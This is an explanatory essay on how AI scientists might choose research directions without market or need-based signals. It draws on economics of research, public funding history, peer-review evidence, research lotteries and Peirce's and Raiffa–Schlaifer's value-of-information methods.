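# How AI-driven science should choose research directions without market or need-based signals

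## How do markets and human needs steer science, and when would they stop?

No society has the money or time to pursue every research question at once. A research direction is a line of questions to which people commit staff, compute and laboratory time, such as malaria vaccines or the physics of superconductors. Two kinds of information now guide most choices between directions. The market signal is evidence of the value of research from prices, expected profit and customers' willingness to pay. The need-based signal is evidence from measured harm or lack. For example, a health ministry that counts deaths from tuberculosis has a reason to fund work on the disease whether or not patients could pay for a cure.

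AI systems are starting to do research themselves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term AI scientist for a system that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out whole studies with minimal human supervision. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes this from a scientific assistant, which searches literature or analyses data under close human direction. King's early robot scientist, Adam, held competing hypotheses about yeast genes, picked experiments that would tell them apart, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. But its designers had chosen yeast genetics. If AI scientists come to do most research, somebody or something must choose what to study on a far larger scale, possibly when prices and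 measured needs no longer give much guidance.

### How expected sales steer a firm

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, surveyed what economists then knew about inventors and stressed how strongly the prospect of profit moves them. Demand and cost play the major roles, and the state of scientific knowledge matters largely because it changes the cost. For a single project the reasoning comes down to one line:

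expected profit = (chance of success × number of buyers × margin per buyer) − cost of the research

In a hypothetical case, a drug company can afford one of two projects, each costing $100 million and each with a 20% chance of success. The first drug would serve 2 million patients, who would each bring in $500 above the cost of making it. The expected profit is 0.2 × 2 million × $500 − $100 million, or $100 million. The second would serve 10 million patients, who could each bring in only $5 above that cost, so the company would expect to lose $90 million. A company seeking profit would therefore not develop the second drug, even though it would help five times as many people.

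Real companies have made this calculation. In the late 1990s, doctors treating sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal if untreated, still relied on an arsenic-based drug that killed roughly one patient in 20. There was a less dangerous alternative, but the company that produced it gave it up in 1995 for lack of profit (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*).

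### Why markets underinvest in basic research

Sleeping sickness had identifiable patients who wanted a product, but basic research often has no such customer, rich or poor. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) gave economists their standard account of this problem. That account starts from the premise that most basic knowledge is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without using it up and that it is hard to stop others from using it.

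Arrow gives three reasons why a market will spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and nobody can fully insure it, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. Second, the results are hard to own. Anyone who buys information can reproduce it at little or no cost, and buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Third, information can serve any number of users once it exists, so the best price for it is zero, which gives nobody a reward for producing it. Patents restore some of the reward, but only by restricting use.

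Suppose the drug company considers a $100 million study of how parasite cells work, and the results would eventually be worth $1 billion, spread over many firms. If the company can capture 5% of that, it gets $50 million back and loses $50 million. If it declines the study for that reason, society forgoes a net gain of $900 million.

Arrow argues that the shortfall is worst for basic research, because its output serves only as an input to further research. His example is a metal that turns out to resist heat. Manufacturers who use the metal might conceivably pay for the discovery. But a second inventor who reads about it and then tests chemically related metals has also used the discovery, and so has everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent system could trace everyone who owes payment for it. The value of knowledge for producing more knowledge is also much more uncertain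 than its value in production, so buyers are more likely to underestimate it.

Markets may also favour the wrong kinds of invention. Using a model of inventions that cut costs, Arrow tentatively infers a bias against major inventions. In a small example that reproduces this result, a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10. Buyers take 12 units minus one for every dollar of price, so they buy two. An inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge manufacturers a $1 royalty. The price stays at $10 and the inventor collects the whole $2 gain. An inventor who cuts the cost to $2 does best with a $5 royalty. The price then falls to $7, sales rise to five units and the inventor earns $25, but buyers gain a further $10.50 that the inventor doesn't capture. The inventor therefore receives all of the gain from the small improvement but only about 70% of the gain from the large one.

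Nelson later revised parts of this picture in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). He had once thought that basic research proceeded with little interest in practical use, but after studying the transistor, he concluded that physicists often work on puzzles raised by technology. He also came to think it distorting to describe universities merely as a response to market failure, since "the market doesn't work here" explains very little about how universities do work. Market failure is similarly little help to anyone looking for a rule for choosing research. Arrow's argument supports public funding of research but doesn't settle which research to fund, and Arrow himself called the decision about which contracts to award the more serious problem.

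### How need is measured, and how far research follows it

The obvious alternative to asking what people will pay is asking what hurts them. Health is where this has gone furthest. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, gives the calculation for a disease:

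DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) combine the years lost to early death, measured against a reference life expectancy, with the years lived with illness, weighted by severity. If the reference is 85 years, a death at 30 adds 55 DALYs, while ten years of back pain with a weight of, say, 0.2 add two. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and collaborators based their fair-share principle on measures of this kind. Under this principle, leaving aside how tractable each disease is, research on it should be proportional to its share of the suffering caused by all diseases.

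Actual research differs greatly from that. In *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) matched 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with the burden of 16 groups of diseases. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of the papers than of the DALYs, while cardiovascular diseases, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller share. The heavily studied diseases tended to be those that mainly affect regions that do a lot of research.

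Between 1999 and 2019 the gap between the distributions of research and disease burden halved, because infectious disease receded while research stayed roughly where it was. When Schmallenbach and colleagues held research shares at their 1999 values and let only the disease burden change, the gap shrank by almost exactly as much. Allowing research ten years to catch up made no difference. The exception was COVID-19, when respiratory infections and tuberculosis went from 3% of disease-specific papers in 2019 to 12–14% in the next two years. So need can redirect science quickly, at least when it is sudden and affects rich countries too.

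Funding figures look similar to paper counts, which are only a proxy for money. An influential 1999 study found that disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) explained 39% of the variation in US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding across diseases. Congress then asked for a review of the agency's priorities. *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health* reports a figure of 33% for 2006. The *G-FINDER 2024 Executive summary* (2025), part of a regular survey of research on neglected diseases, reports that in 2023 funders worldwide spent essentially nothing on research into yaws and nothing on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Tuberculosis research received $806 million that year against an agreed annual target of $5 billion, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025).

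Other well-known numbers should be read with more care. Campaigners in the 1990s said that 10% of health research money went to diseases that made up 90% of the burden, which they called the "10/90 gap", but researchers dispute the basis for it. WHO's *Investments on grants for biomedical research* (2026) reports that 0.2% of 2023 grant money went to low-income countries. That figure covers 13 funders, leaves out the Gates Foundation, and shows where the recipients were rather than which diseases they studied.

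Measuring a need also doesn't guarantee funding to meet it, and funding can shrink while the need remains just as visible. A cure for sleeping sickness that takes a single dose of tablets was registered in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in June 2026. It exists because the drugmaker Sanofi worked with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, one of about a dozen partnerships that develop medicines with no commercial prospects. Funding for the partnerships' neglected-disease research fell for five straight years to a record low in 2023, and Anderson quotes a senior German research official telling them that funders could no longer promise to keep good partnerships going.

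There are also reasons to doubt that research should follow burden exactly. In 2019 back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%, so the fair-share principle would fund them almost equally, even though back pain doesn't kill. Wang, who raises the example, adds that burden doesn't measure the cost of making progress, and that official estimates attribute harm to diseases rather than to underlying causes such as social conditions. DALYs are therefore a rough guide, but most of science outside medicine has nothing comparable.

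### Four ways the signals could fail

A future without market signals could come about in at least four ways, and they would damage different things.

Needs might stop steering science if they were largely met. As a disease disappears, the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) lost to it fall to zero, and a rule based on burden no longer favours work on it. This happens disease by disease. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026). So far, though, need has mostly shifted to heart disease and other chronic conditions. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything that people now do for practical reasons. He suggests that wants might not run out even there,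 because people could want newly invented goods, ambitious social projects, or simply more than their neighbours have. If people mainly competed for rank, markets would still produce prices, but those prices would steer science towards goods that benefit one person at another's expense.

Buying power might instead become concentrated, so that demand reflects who owns things. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models an economy in which wages can collapse once machines can do every task that people do, even while output keeps growing. Income then depends on owning capital. If nine in ten of the first drug's 2 million patients, at $500 each, lost their income, expected revenue would fall from $200 million to $20 million and the company would drop the project, although just as many people would be ill. The need-based signal would survive,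 since someone could still count the sick. Redistribution would also repair the market signal, so this failure is more a political problem than a lack of knowledge.

Some knowledge is already too remote from use for anyone to price it, which is Arrow's problem. Nelson's later work makes this problem look harder than Arrow's did. He writes that in many cases the people involved did not even imagine the path that research eventually took, much less assign it a probability. Estimates of disease burden don't help either, because nobody can count the harm that an undiscovered theorem would prevent. AI need not deepen this ignorance, but it could make it more important. If AI scientists do much more basic research than people ever have, a larger share of all research will have neither market prices nor estimates of need to guide it.

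Automated buyers might also replace human ones. Tomašev and colleagues envisage an economy in which AI agents and human researchers negotiate and trade for data, laboratory access and other resources, and proposals for designing such markets already exist. Suppose one agent buys assay data from a second to improve a model that it rents to a third. Each price then reflects what is useful for the next agent's task. If the final buyer is a person who wants a medicine, the prices still indirectly reflect that person's demand. If the final buyer is an agent whose budget and goals nobody has revisited, the prices reflect those goals instead, though the market could look just as busy from the outside.

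Basic research is already remote from demand, but the other failures are partly hypothetical. In 2026 demand still steers most research, many needs remain unmet, and people and their institutions do most of the buying. Unequal buying power already distorts the research agenda, as with neglected diseases, but far less than it would if most people had almost nothing to spend.

### Why cheap ideas leave a choice to make

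Even if AI scientists could generate hypotheses about every question, they would still need a rule for choosing which to test. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing one more hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it against the world stays high, which they call the validation bottleneck. If an AI system proposes a million drug candidates and the available laboratories can test a thousand a year, only one in a thousand can be tested in the first year.

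Medicine shows how hard the bottleneck can be to remove. Despite better computational design, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has roughly doubled every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips). Trials need volunteers, whose supply is limited. AI could worsen the shortage, since treatments tailored to small groups of patients leave fewer people eligible for each trial. Some tests also take a long time, because a treatment for a chronic illness needs years of follow-up and a drought-resistant crop has to grow through actual seasons.

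Simulations and old data can weed out weak ideas before any laboratory work, but they can't settle most questions, because observational records mainly establish correlations and simulations leave out parts of the world that may matter. Some bottlenecks will ease. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and automated laboratories can already run some experiments in a closed loop. Mathematics hardly needs laboratories, and AI systems have been solving long-standing problems there. But the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large deployment of the most advanced models. Even where results are easy to check, somebody has to decide which problems deserve that much compute.

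Because the bottleneck is uneven, it also steers research. Fields where a computer can check the answer will probably move fastest, and AI scientists with no other guidance may well drift towards them, whatever the answers are worth to anyone. King thinks that humans are still better at identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable". Tomašev and colleagues would have AI scientists rank competing hypotheses by how much a test would teach, its cost, its feasibility, and its value to society. An AI scientist can estimate cost and feasibility from laboratory records and price lists, but to estimate value to society it would currently have to use sales forecasts and disease burdens.

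## How have public funders chosen research that nobody would buy?

Since the Second World War, governments have paid for a great deal of research that has no customer, which makes public science funding the longest trial so far of choosing research directions without a market signal. Vannevar Bush, who did much to start this funding in the United States, wanted the government to pay and scientists to pick their own subjects. Michael Polanyi explained how their separate choices could add up to a sensible whole. Alvin Weinberg doubted that they would, at least once projects became expensive. Funding agencies handed most decisions to committees of experts, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well these committees choose.

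### Bush's case for free basic research

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, directed the US government's wartime research office. His report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), helped bring about the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950. Bush described basic research as work done without thought of practical ends. He called its results scientific capital, a stock of general knowledge that later inventions draw on.

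He didn't expect industry to build up this stock, because firms work under commercial pressure and towards goals set in advance. By his estimates, industry and government raised their research spending from $140 million in 1930 to $309 million in 1940, and almost all of it went to applied work. Spending by universities and research institutes, which did most of the basic research, rose from about $25 million to $35.5 million.

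Bush also argued that nobody can predict the result of a particular basic investigation, but that some fraction of them are statistically certain to prove highly useful. Suppose that a project costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a discovery worth $500 million. On average it returns five times its cost. But a funder that backs only ten such projects has a 90% chance of getting nothing. A funder that backs 1,000 can expect about ten discoveries, and its chance of getting nothing is below one in 20,000, provided that the projects succeed or fail independently. This is a good reason for a government to fund basic research, but it doesn't help the government choose the 1,000 projects.

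Bush wanted the new agency to have stable funds and to let universities and their scientists choose the people, methods and subjects. He expected progress against heart disease and cancer to come from discoveries in subjects unrelated to either, so he wanted all the sciences underlying medicine to advance together. He wanted more government direction in development, because penicillin had reached the troops quickly when the government coordinated the work. He also wanted active public support for research into areas such as housing, agriculture and public health.

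### Polanyi's republic of science

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, used a jigsaw puzzle to explain how scientists who each follow their own curiosity can produce more than a heap of unrelated facts. In his example, many helpers have to finish a giant puzzle as fast as possible. If they split up the pieces and worked separately, few of the pieces in each share would fit together. Giving each helper a full set would be little better than employing one good helper. They do best working on the same puzzle together, where each can see every piece the others fit and look for the next step it makes possible. If a supervisor decided every move, the team could work only as fast as one person could think.

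Polanyi, a former professor of physical chemistry, thought that scientists coordinate their work by adjusting to each other, and that the market is a special case of this kind of coordination. Buyers and sellers adjust to each other through prices, and scientists do so through published results. Prices also give people a reason to economise, as professional standards do in science. Scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, its scientific value (accuracy, importance to theory and the interest of the subject) and its originality. The first two criteria encourage researchers to conform, while the third encourages dissent.

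Each scientist understands only a small part of science, but Polanyi argued that scientists can also judge work in neighbouring fields. Their areas of judgement overlap, and chains of these overlaps keep standards roughly the same across all of science, even between fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. On this view, if journals in one field accept much weaker work than journals in another, the first field has too much money and the second too little. Funders should keep moving money towards the fields where another pound buys the best science.

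Polanyi scorned attempts to steer science towards public benefit: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bombs exploded within months. The story shows that nobody could have funded Einstein's work for its applications. It is weaker evidence against steering in general, because the bomb came out of one of the most tightly directed research programmes in history. Polanyi's argument made an exception for emergencies of this kind and did not cover industrial and government laboratories.

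Polanyi's other evidence was an episode he had seen from inside. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. The lists were vague, the universities ignored them, and the scheme was over within a year. Polanyi had urged the universities to go on appointing the most eminent candidate available, whatever the subject. Manchester had done so with its chair of physics and got a succession of leaders in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The episode suggests that a list of gaps is a poor guide to where discoveries are near, though one failed committee hardly proves that planning is impossible.

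The larger problem is the system's aim. Polanyi's scientists maximise scientific merit as scientists judge it, and he regarded practical benefits as incidental. Even if the system worked perfectly, it could leave a disease such as sleeping sickness unstudied.

### Weinberg's criteria, applied to two fields

US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Weinberg (1963), in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, argued that society would soon have to choose between whole fields, and that if scientists didn't choose, budget officials would. He ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large nuclear research centre, and knew the committees that advised the government. He thought they could judge how well a group would do a piece of research but not whether it was worth doing, because "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the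 same". A panel of oceanographers, for example, would always want more oceanography.

Weinberg therefore separated two kinds of criteria. The internal ones ask whether a field is ripe for progress and whether its scientists are competent, which only insiders can answer. The external ones ask why anyone should pursue the field at all:

- Technological merit is the field's usefulness for a technical goal that is itself worthwhile.
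- Scientific merit is how much the field illuminates the sciences around it.
- Social merit is its contribution to human welfare and values.

Weinberg counted scientific merit as an external criterion because he wanted scientists in neighbouring fields to judge it. His panel on high-energy physics, which studies the particles inside atomic nuclei, would include people from low-energy physics, and other panels would likewise include people from neighbouring fields. This resembles Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods, except that Weinberg wanted neighbouring scientists to have a formal say over funding.

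He tried the criteria on five fields. Two of them, both basic sciences, came out very differently:

| Criterion | Molecular biology | High-energy physics |
|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | Highest grade | High: plenty to do, and physicists know how to do it |
| Competence | Highest grade | Highest grade |
| Scientific merit | A+, because much of biology depends on it | Low, because few findings affect other sciences |
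| Technological merit | Probably very high, through medicine | Close to nil |
| Social merit | Very high | Close to nil, unless East and West built an accelerator together |

Weinberg concluded that molecular biology should have as much support as it could absorb. He wouldn't have minded the low grades he gave high-energy physics if the field had needed few resources, but it employed brilliant people who could have done more elsewhere.

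Victor Weisskopf, who then headed the European particle physics laboratory CERN, objected in *Two Open Letters* (1964), an exchange with Weinberg. Weisskopf accepted all three of Weinberg's external criteria but rejected the grade Weinberg gave high-energy physics. He argued that the structure of protons and neutrons could not be remote from the rest of science, because they make up ordinary matter. Most scientists had no use for relativity in their own work either, he said, yet it had changed everyone's understanding of space and time. Weinberg replied that relativity had cost little to discover. He thought quantum mechanics was a better comparison. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding back all of physical science, and he knew of few fields that needed results from high-energy physics in that way.

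So two physicists agreed on the criteria and still disagreed about the answer. Weinberg gave no weights for combining the grades, and the grades depend on guesses about what a field will lead to. He admitted that nobody could have foreseen how useful nuclear magnetic resonance would be to chemists. He also acknowledged a bias towards his own field, nuclear energy, which he graded highly for social and technical merit. He thought that 10 to 15 years of work could produce breeder reactors able to draw on the earth's uranium and thorium for millions of years. Sixty years later, breeder reactors supply hardly any of the world's electricity.

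I think the criteria were still useful, because Weisskopf had to argue openly about effects on other sciences and could not simply appeal to the excellence of his colleagues.

### How well expert panels choose

Public funders mostly use peer review instead of Polanyi's rule or Weinberg's. Experts score proposals one by one. At the NIH, an application goes to one of about 200 specialist committees. Its score becomes a percentile rank, where lower is better, and each institute funds applications roughly in order of rank until its money runs out.

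One study tested these ranks on 137,215 grants that the agency awarded between 1980 and 2008. It left out rejected applications because a grant itself helps a scientist publish, which would have distorted the comparison. It compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and held constant the applicant's publications, citations, experience, earlier grants and institution. A rank one standard deviation worse, about ten points, was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The committees evidently found useful information in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

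That result is weaker evidence for peer review today because the study included many grants whose ranks would now be too poor to win funding. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data using only the 102,740 grants ranked at 20 or better, the cutoff the agency now has to use. Within that group, rank explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A more productive grant had a better rank than a less productive one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect rank of zero, 17% produced no citations.

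The two results are compatible. Among the top grants, each point of worse rank corresponded to about 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point difference corresponded to about 96. But the standard deviation of citations across all the grants was 574, about six times that difference. Committees can tell strong proposals from weak ones, and they can identify the top 2% or so, but between ranks 3 and 20 they are close to guessing. Citations are only a proxy for value, and neither analysis can show what became of the ideas that committees turned down, where Polanyi thought the worst mistakes would be.

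One problem is that reviewers disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the proposal.

Discussion helps less than it appears to, because it brings reviewers on the same panel into agreement but not one panel with another. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

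Reviewers also agree least about the top-scoring applications, where funding decisions are hardest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

Funders could average more reviews. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, worked out how many they would need, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They first estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. A standard formula then gives the reliability of an average:

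reliability of k reviews = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one review. At the Research Council of Norway r was 0.23, so four reviews have a combined reliability of about 0.54, and it takes 11 to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for "good". The four funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviews to pass it, but they used between three and five on average.

Choosing better reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, such as being harsh. Reviewers picked for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than others, perhaps because specialists know of more points on which people can reasonably differ. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that some disagreement is healthy for that reason, but a funder still has to decide whether to fund each proposal.

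### Funding people for longer

Funders can also choose a scientist instead of a project, as Polanyi recommended for university chairs, and then wait. The best-known test of this approach is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It examines the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that appoints biomedical researchers for renewable terms of several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and required applicants to say in advance what their projects would deliver.

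The institute picks outstanding people, so a simple comparison would mostly measure how well it selects them. The economists instead compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighted the two groups to make them alike, and looked at how each group's output changed over time. Appointment increased the number of papers an investigator published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. This rise in both highly cited and poorly cited papers is what one would expect if the funding made them take more risks.

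The result suggests that the timing of evaluation affects which research directions scientists choose. A scientist who must show results in three years has good reason to avoid a question that might take eight. But it doesn't follow that every agency should copy the institute. Its investigators also get generous budgets, which may account for part of the gain, and they were already among the best in their fields. A scheme that relies on past success also has little basis for judging newcomers.

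### Drawing lots

If committees can't rank the best proposals, they could use the method Fang and colleagues suggest, in which reviewers pick out the top fifth and then chance, or the agency's priorities, decides which of those to fund. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for one of its schemes.

The largest British trial began in 2022, with grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes the trial's two stages. Fellows of the academy first check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and about 60% do. A lottery then picks the winners from those that pass. In the 2025–26 round the academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If the usual 60% passed the first stage,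 each application in the lottery had a nearly one-in-three chance of winning.

Applications rose by about 70% after the change, and the applicants were more diverse. Researchers of Asian or Asian British background went from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after, so most of the change seems to come from who applied. The academy presents it as a success of randomisation, and it may be. A fair draw can't favour anyone, so any remaining gap must come from the threshold or from luck.

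Nobody yet knows whether the lottery funds better or worse research. The grants run for up to two years, so a three-year trial can't show much, and the academy has extended the scheme to 2028. The lottery does make it easier to measure what a grant achieves, because applicants who passed the threshold but lost the draw are a control group for the winners. To learn whether a panel would have chosen better than chance, the academy would also need reviewers to rank the eligible proposals but still award the grants by lottery.

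### Why a high average return doesn't settle the choice

For all these faults, research as a whole seems to pay extremely well. The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers made a simple estimate in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They treat economic growth as the product of the money that society spends on innovation:

return per dollar = growth rate ÷ (discount rate × share of income spent on research)

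Suppose a country spends 2.7% of one year's income on research and development, and this permanently raises its income by 1.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of a year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a return of about $13 per dollar spent. Allowing for delays and for the other investment that growth requires lowers the figure, though Jones and Summers found it hard to get below $4. Counting health gains can raise it above $20.

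The strength of this method is that it needs no information about individual projects, so nobody has to trace which firm copied which idea, the task that Arrow thought impossible. For the same reason, it can't guide a choice between projects. An average of $13 could mean that every field returns $13, or that half the budget returns $26 and the other half nothing. A government that learned the average would have a strong case for spending more, but the average wouldn't help it choose between molecular biology and high-energy physics. Even the average depends on measured income, and so on market prices. If prices stopped reflecting what people need, it would become hard to say what research as a whole was worth.

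### What would carry over to machine researchers

Bush's argument for breadth applies to AI scientists too, since their discoveries would presumably also come from unexpected places. But the arithmetic behind the argument assumes that projects fail independently, and copies of one model might make the same mistake in all of the thousand projects they design. The formula for averaging reviews also assumes independent errors. An AI system could produce 14 reviews of a proposal for almost nothing, but they would add little if all 14 contained the same mistake.

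Polanyi's jigsaw might work better with machines than with people, since an AI scientist can read far more of what the others publish. But his method for moving money between fields would work worse. He told universities to watch where distinguished scientists were emerging. That is informative because talent is scarce and able people stake their careers on the subjects they choose. An operator can put ten thousand copies of an AI scientist on any subject overnight, so the number working on it would reflect only the operator's decision.

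Reputation also lets funders back people instead of projects. A new AI model has no track record, and its predecessor's may be a poor guide. The lesson about patience could still apply to how AI scientists are trained. An AI scientist has no job to lose, but if its developers reward it for quick, publishable results, it may learn to avoid slow questions, much as a scientist on a short grant does.

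In AI-driven science, lotteries would still save the effort of ranking proposals that nobody can rank. Other advantages of lotteries depend on human applicants. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily when it came from a draw, which hardly matters when the applicant is software.

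Weinberg's criteria may be the easiest to transfer, because they concern fields rather than careers. He applied them only to big science. A small project could score zero on every external criterion and still deserve support if the field was ripe and the scientists were good. In 1963 a project counted as big mainly because of how many talented scientists it needed. With AI scientists, size would more often depend on laboratory time or compute. Much theoretical work might then use few enough resources to be exempt, while researchers would still have to justify a large clinical trial or a new accelerator to outsiders. Weinberg also asked who should define the values behind social merit, and left the question open.

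## Can the value of information rank research questions?

Weinberg graded fields on scientific, technological and social merit but had no common unit for adding up the grades. The value of information might supply one. It is how much a decision is expected to improve if we learn something before deciding, and it doesn't depend on anyone buying the result. If a trial would help doctors choose the better of two treatments, its value is the health patients would gain as a result. In principle, a funder could estimate this gain for every proposed study, subtract the costs and fund the studies with the highest net value first.

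### Peirce's economy of research

The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce's "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879). Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked as a scientist for the US Coast Survey, asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, suggests that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

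Peirce measured ignorance by the probable error of a result, which is roughly how far off it is likely to be. Inexact knowledge wastes resources because people do more than they need to, to be safe. Engineers who are unsure of a load, for example, build a stronger bridge. More observations reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. Halving it takes four times as many independent observations, which cost four times as much if each costs the same.

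He defined the economic urgency of a study as the benefit of a small reduction in error divided by its cost. Under his assumptions this comes to

urgency = (h ÷ k) × r⁴ ÷ √(a + r²)

Here r is the probable error, h reflects how expensive the wasted effort is, and k reflects the cost of the observations. The constant a is in effect the uncertainty that would remain if r were zero. Urgency grows as the cube of r when a is relatively small and as the fourth power when a is relatively large. Doubling the error therefore makes a study 8 to 16 times as urgent, while doubling the benefit or halving the cost makes it only twice as urgent.

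Peirce's rule was to work on the most urgent study until its urgency falls to that of the next, then work on both until their urgency falls to that of a third, and so on. Suppose two studies have the same benefits and costs, urgency grows as the cube of the error, and the errors are 2 and 1. The first study is eight times as urgent, so it gets all the effort until its error is also 1. After that, the two share the effort equally. In modern economic terms, the rule equalises the marginal return on effort.

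The value of one piece of knowledge can also depend on another. In *The Evaluation of Exactitude*, Peirce recalls a survey of the route from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores. The surveyor relied on a driver's guess for one part of the distance and measured the other with extreme precision at great expense, which was pointless while the guess remained so rough.

Equalising marginal returns works only if returns diminish fairly smoothly. Peirce came to doubt that they do, and described the curve as "saw shaped" because a small advance occasionally turns out to be very useful. His example was Lord Rayleigh's slightly better measurement of the density of nitrogen, which led to the discovery of argon. A funder who had watched the returns on measuring gases decline would probably have stopped too early. Peirce also advised spending most new money on opening new fields, where he expected higher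 and longer-lasting returns.

### How to value information before a decision

Peirce's formula takes the benefit of knowledge as given. In 1961 Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out how to calculate it from a particular decision. They had business decisions and profit in mind, and health economists later put health in place of profit. The main quantity is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the gain from removing all uncertainty before a decision:

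EVPI = E[max over d of NB(d, θ)] − max over d of E[NB(d, θ)]

Here, d stands for a possible decision, such as which of two treatments to use, and θ (theta) stands for the unknown facts. NB(d, θ) is the net benefit of decision d if the facts are θ. E means an average over all possible values of θ, weighted by probability, and "max over d" means picking the best decision. The two terms apply E and max in opposite orders, because in the first the decision-maker learns the facts before choosing, while in the second the decision-maker has to choose using averages.

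Suppose a standard treatment gives each patient 10 units of benefit, and a new treatment gives either 14 or 4, with equal chance. The new treatment averages 9, so without more research doctors should use the standard one. If they could learn the truth first, they would use the new treatment if it gives 14 and the standard one otherwise, for an average of 12. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 2 units per patient, and no study of the new treatment can be worth more than that, however well designed.

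The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a study with a particular design, allowing for the chance that its result is wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. After a favourable result, the new treatment has an 80% chance of being worth 14, so its average is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4, or 12, and doctors switch to it. After an unfavourable result, its average is 6, and they stay with the standard treatment, which is worth 10. The two results are equally likely, so patients can expect 11 instead of 10, and the study is worth 1 per person.

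A study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, even though it is more accurate than chance, because a favourable result would raise the new treatment's average only to 10, which is no better than what patients already have.

Partial EVPI is the gain from learning some of the facts exactly while the rest stay uncertain. Suppose the cost of the new treatment is also uncertain and could raise or lower its value by half a unit. Learning the cost alone would move the average from 9 to 9.5 or 8.5. Both are below 10, so doctors would not change their decision, and the partial EVPI of the cost is zero. Learning whether the treatment works would still be worth 2. A funder can use this comparison to decide what a study should measure.

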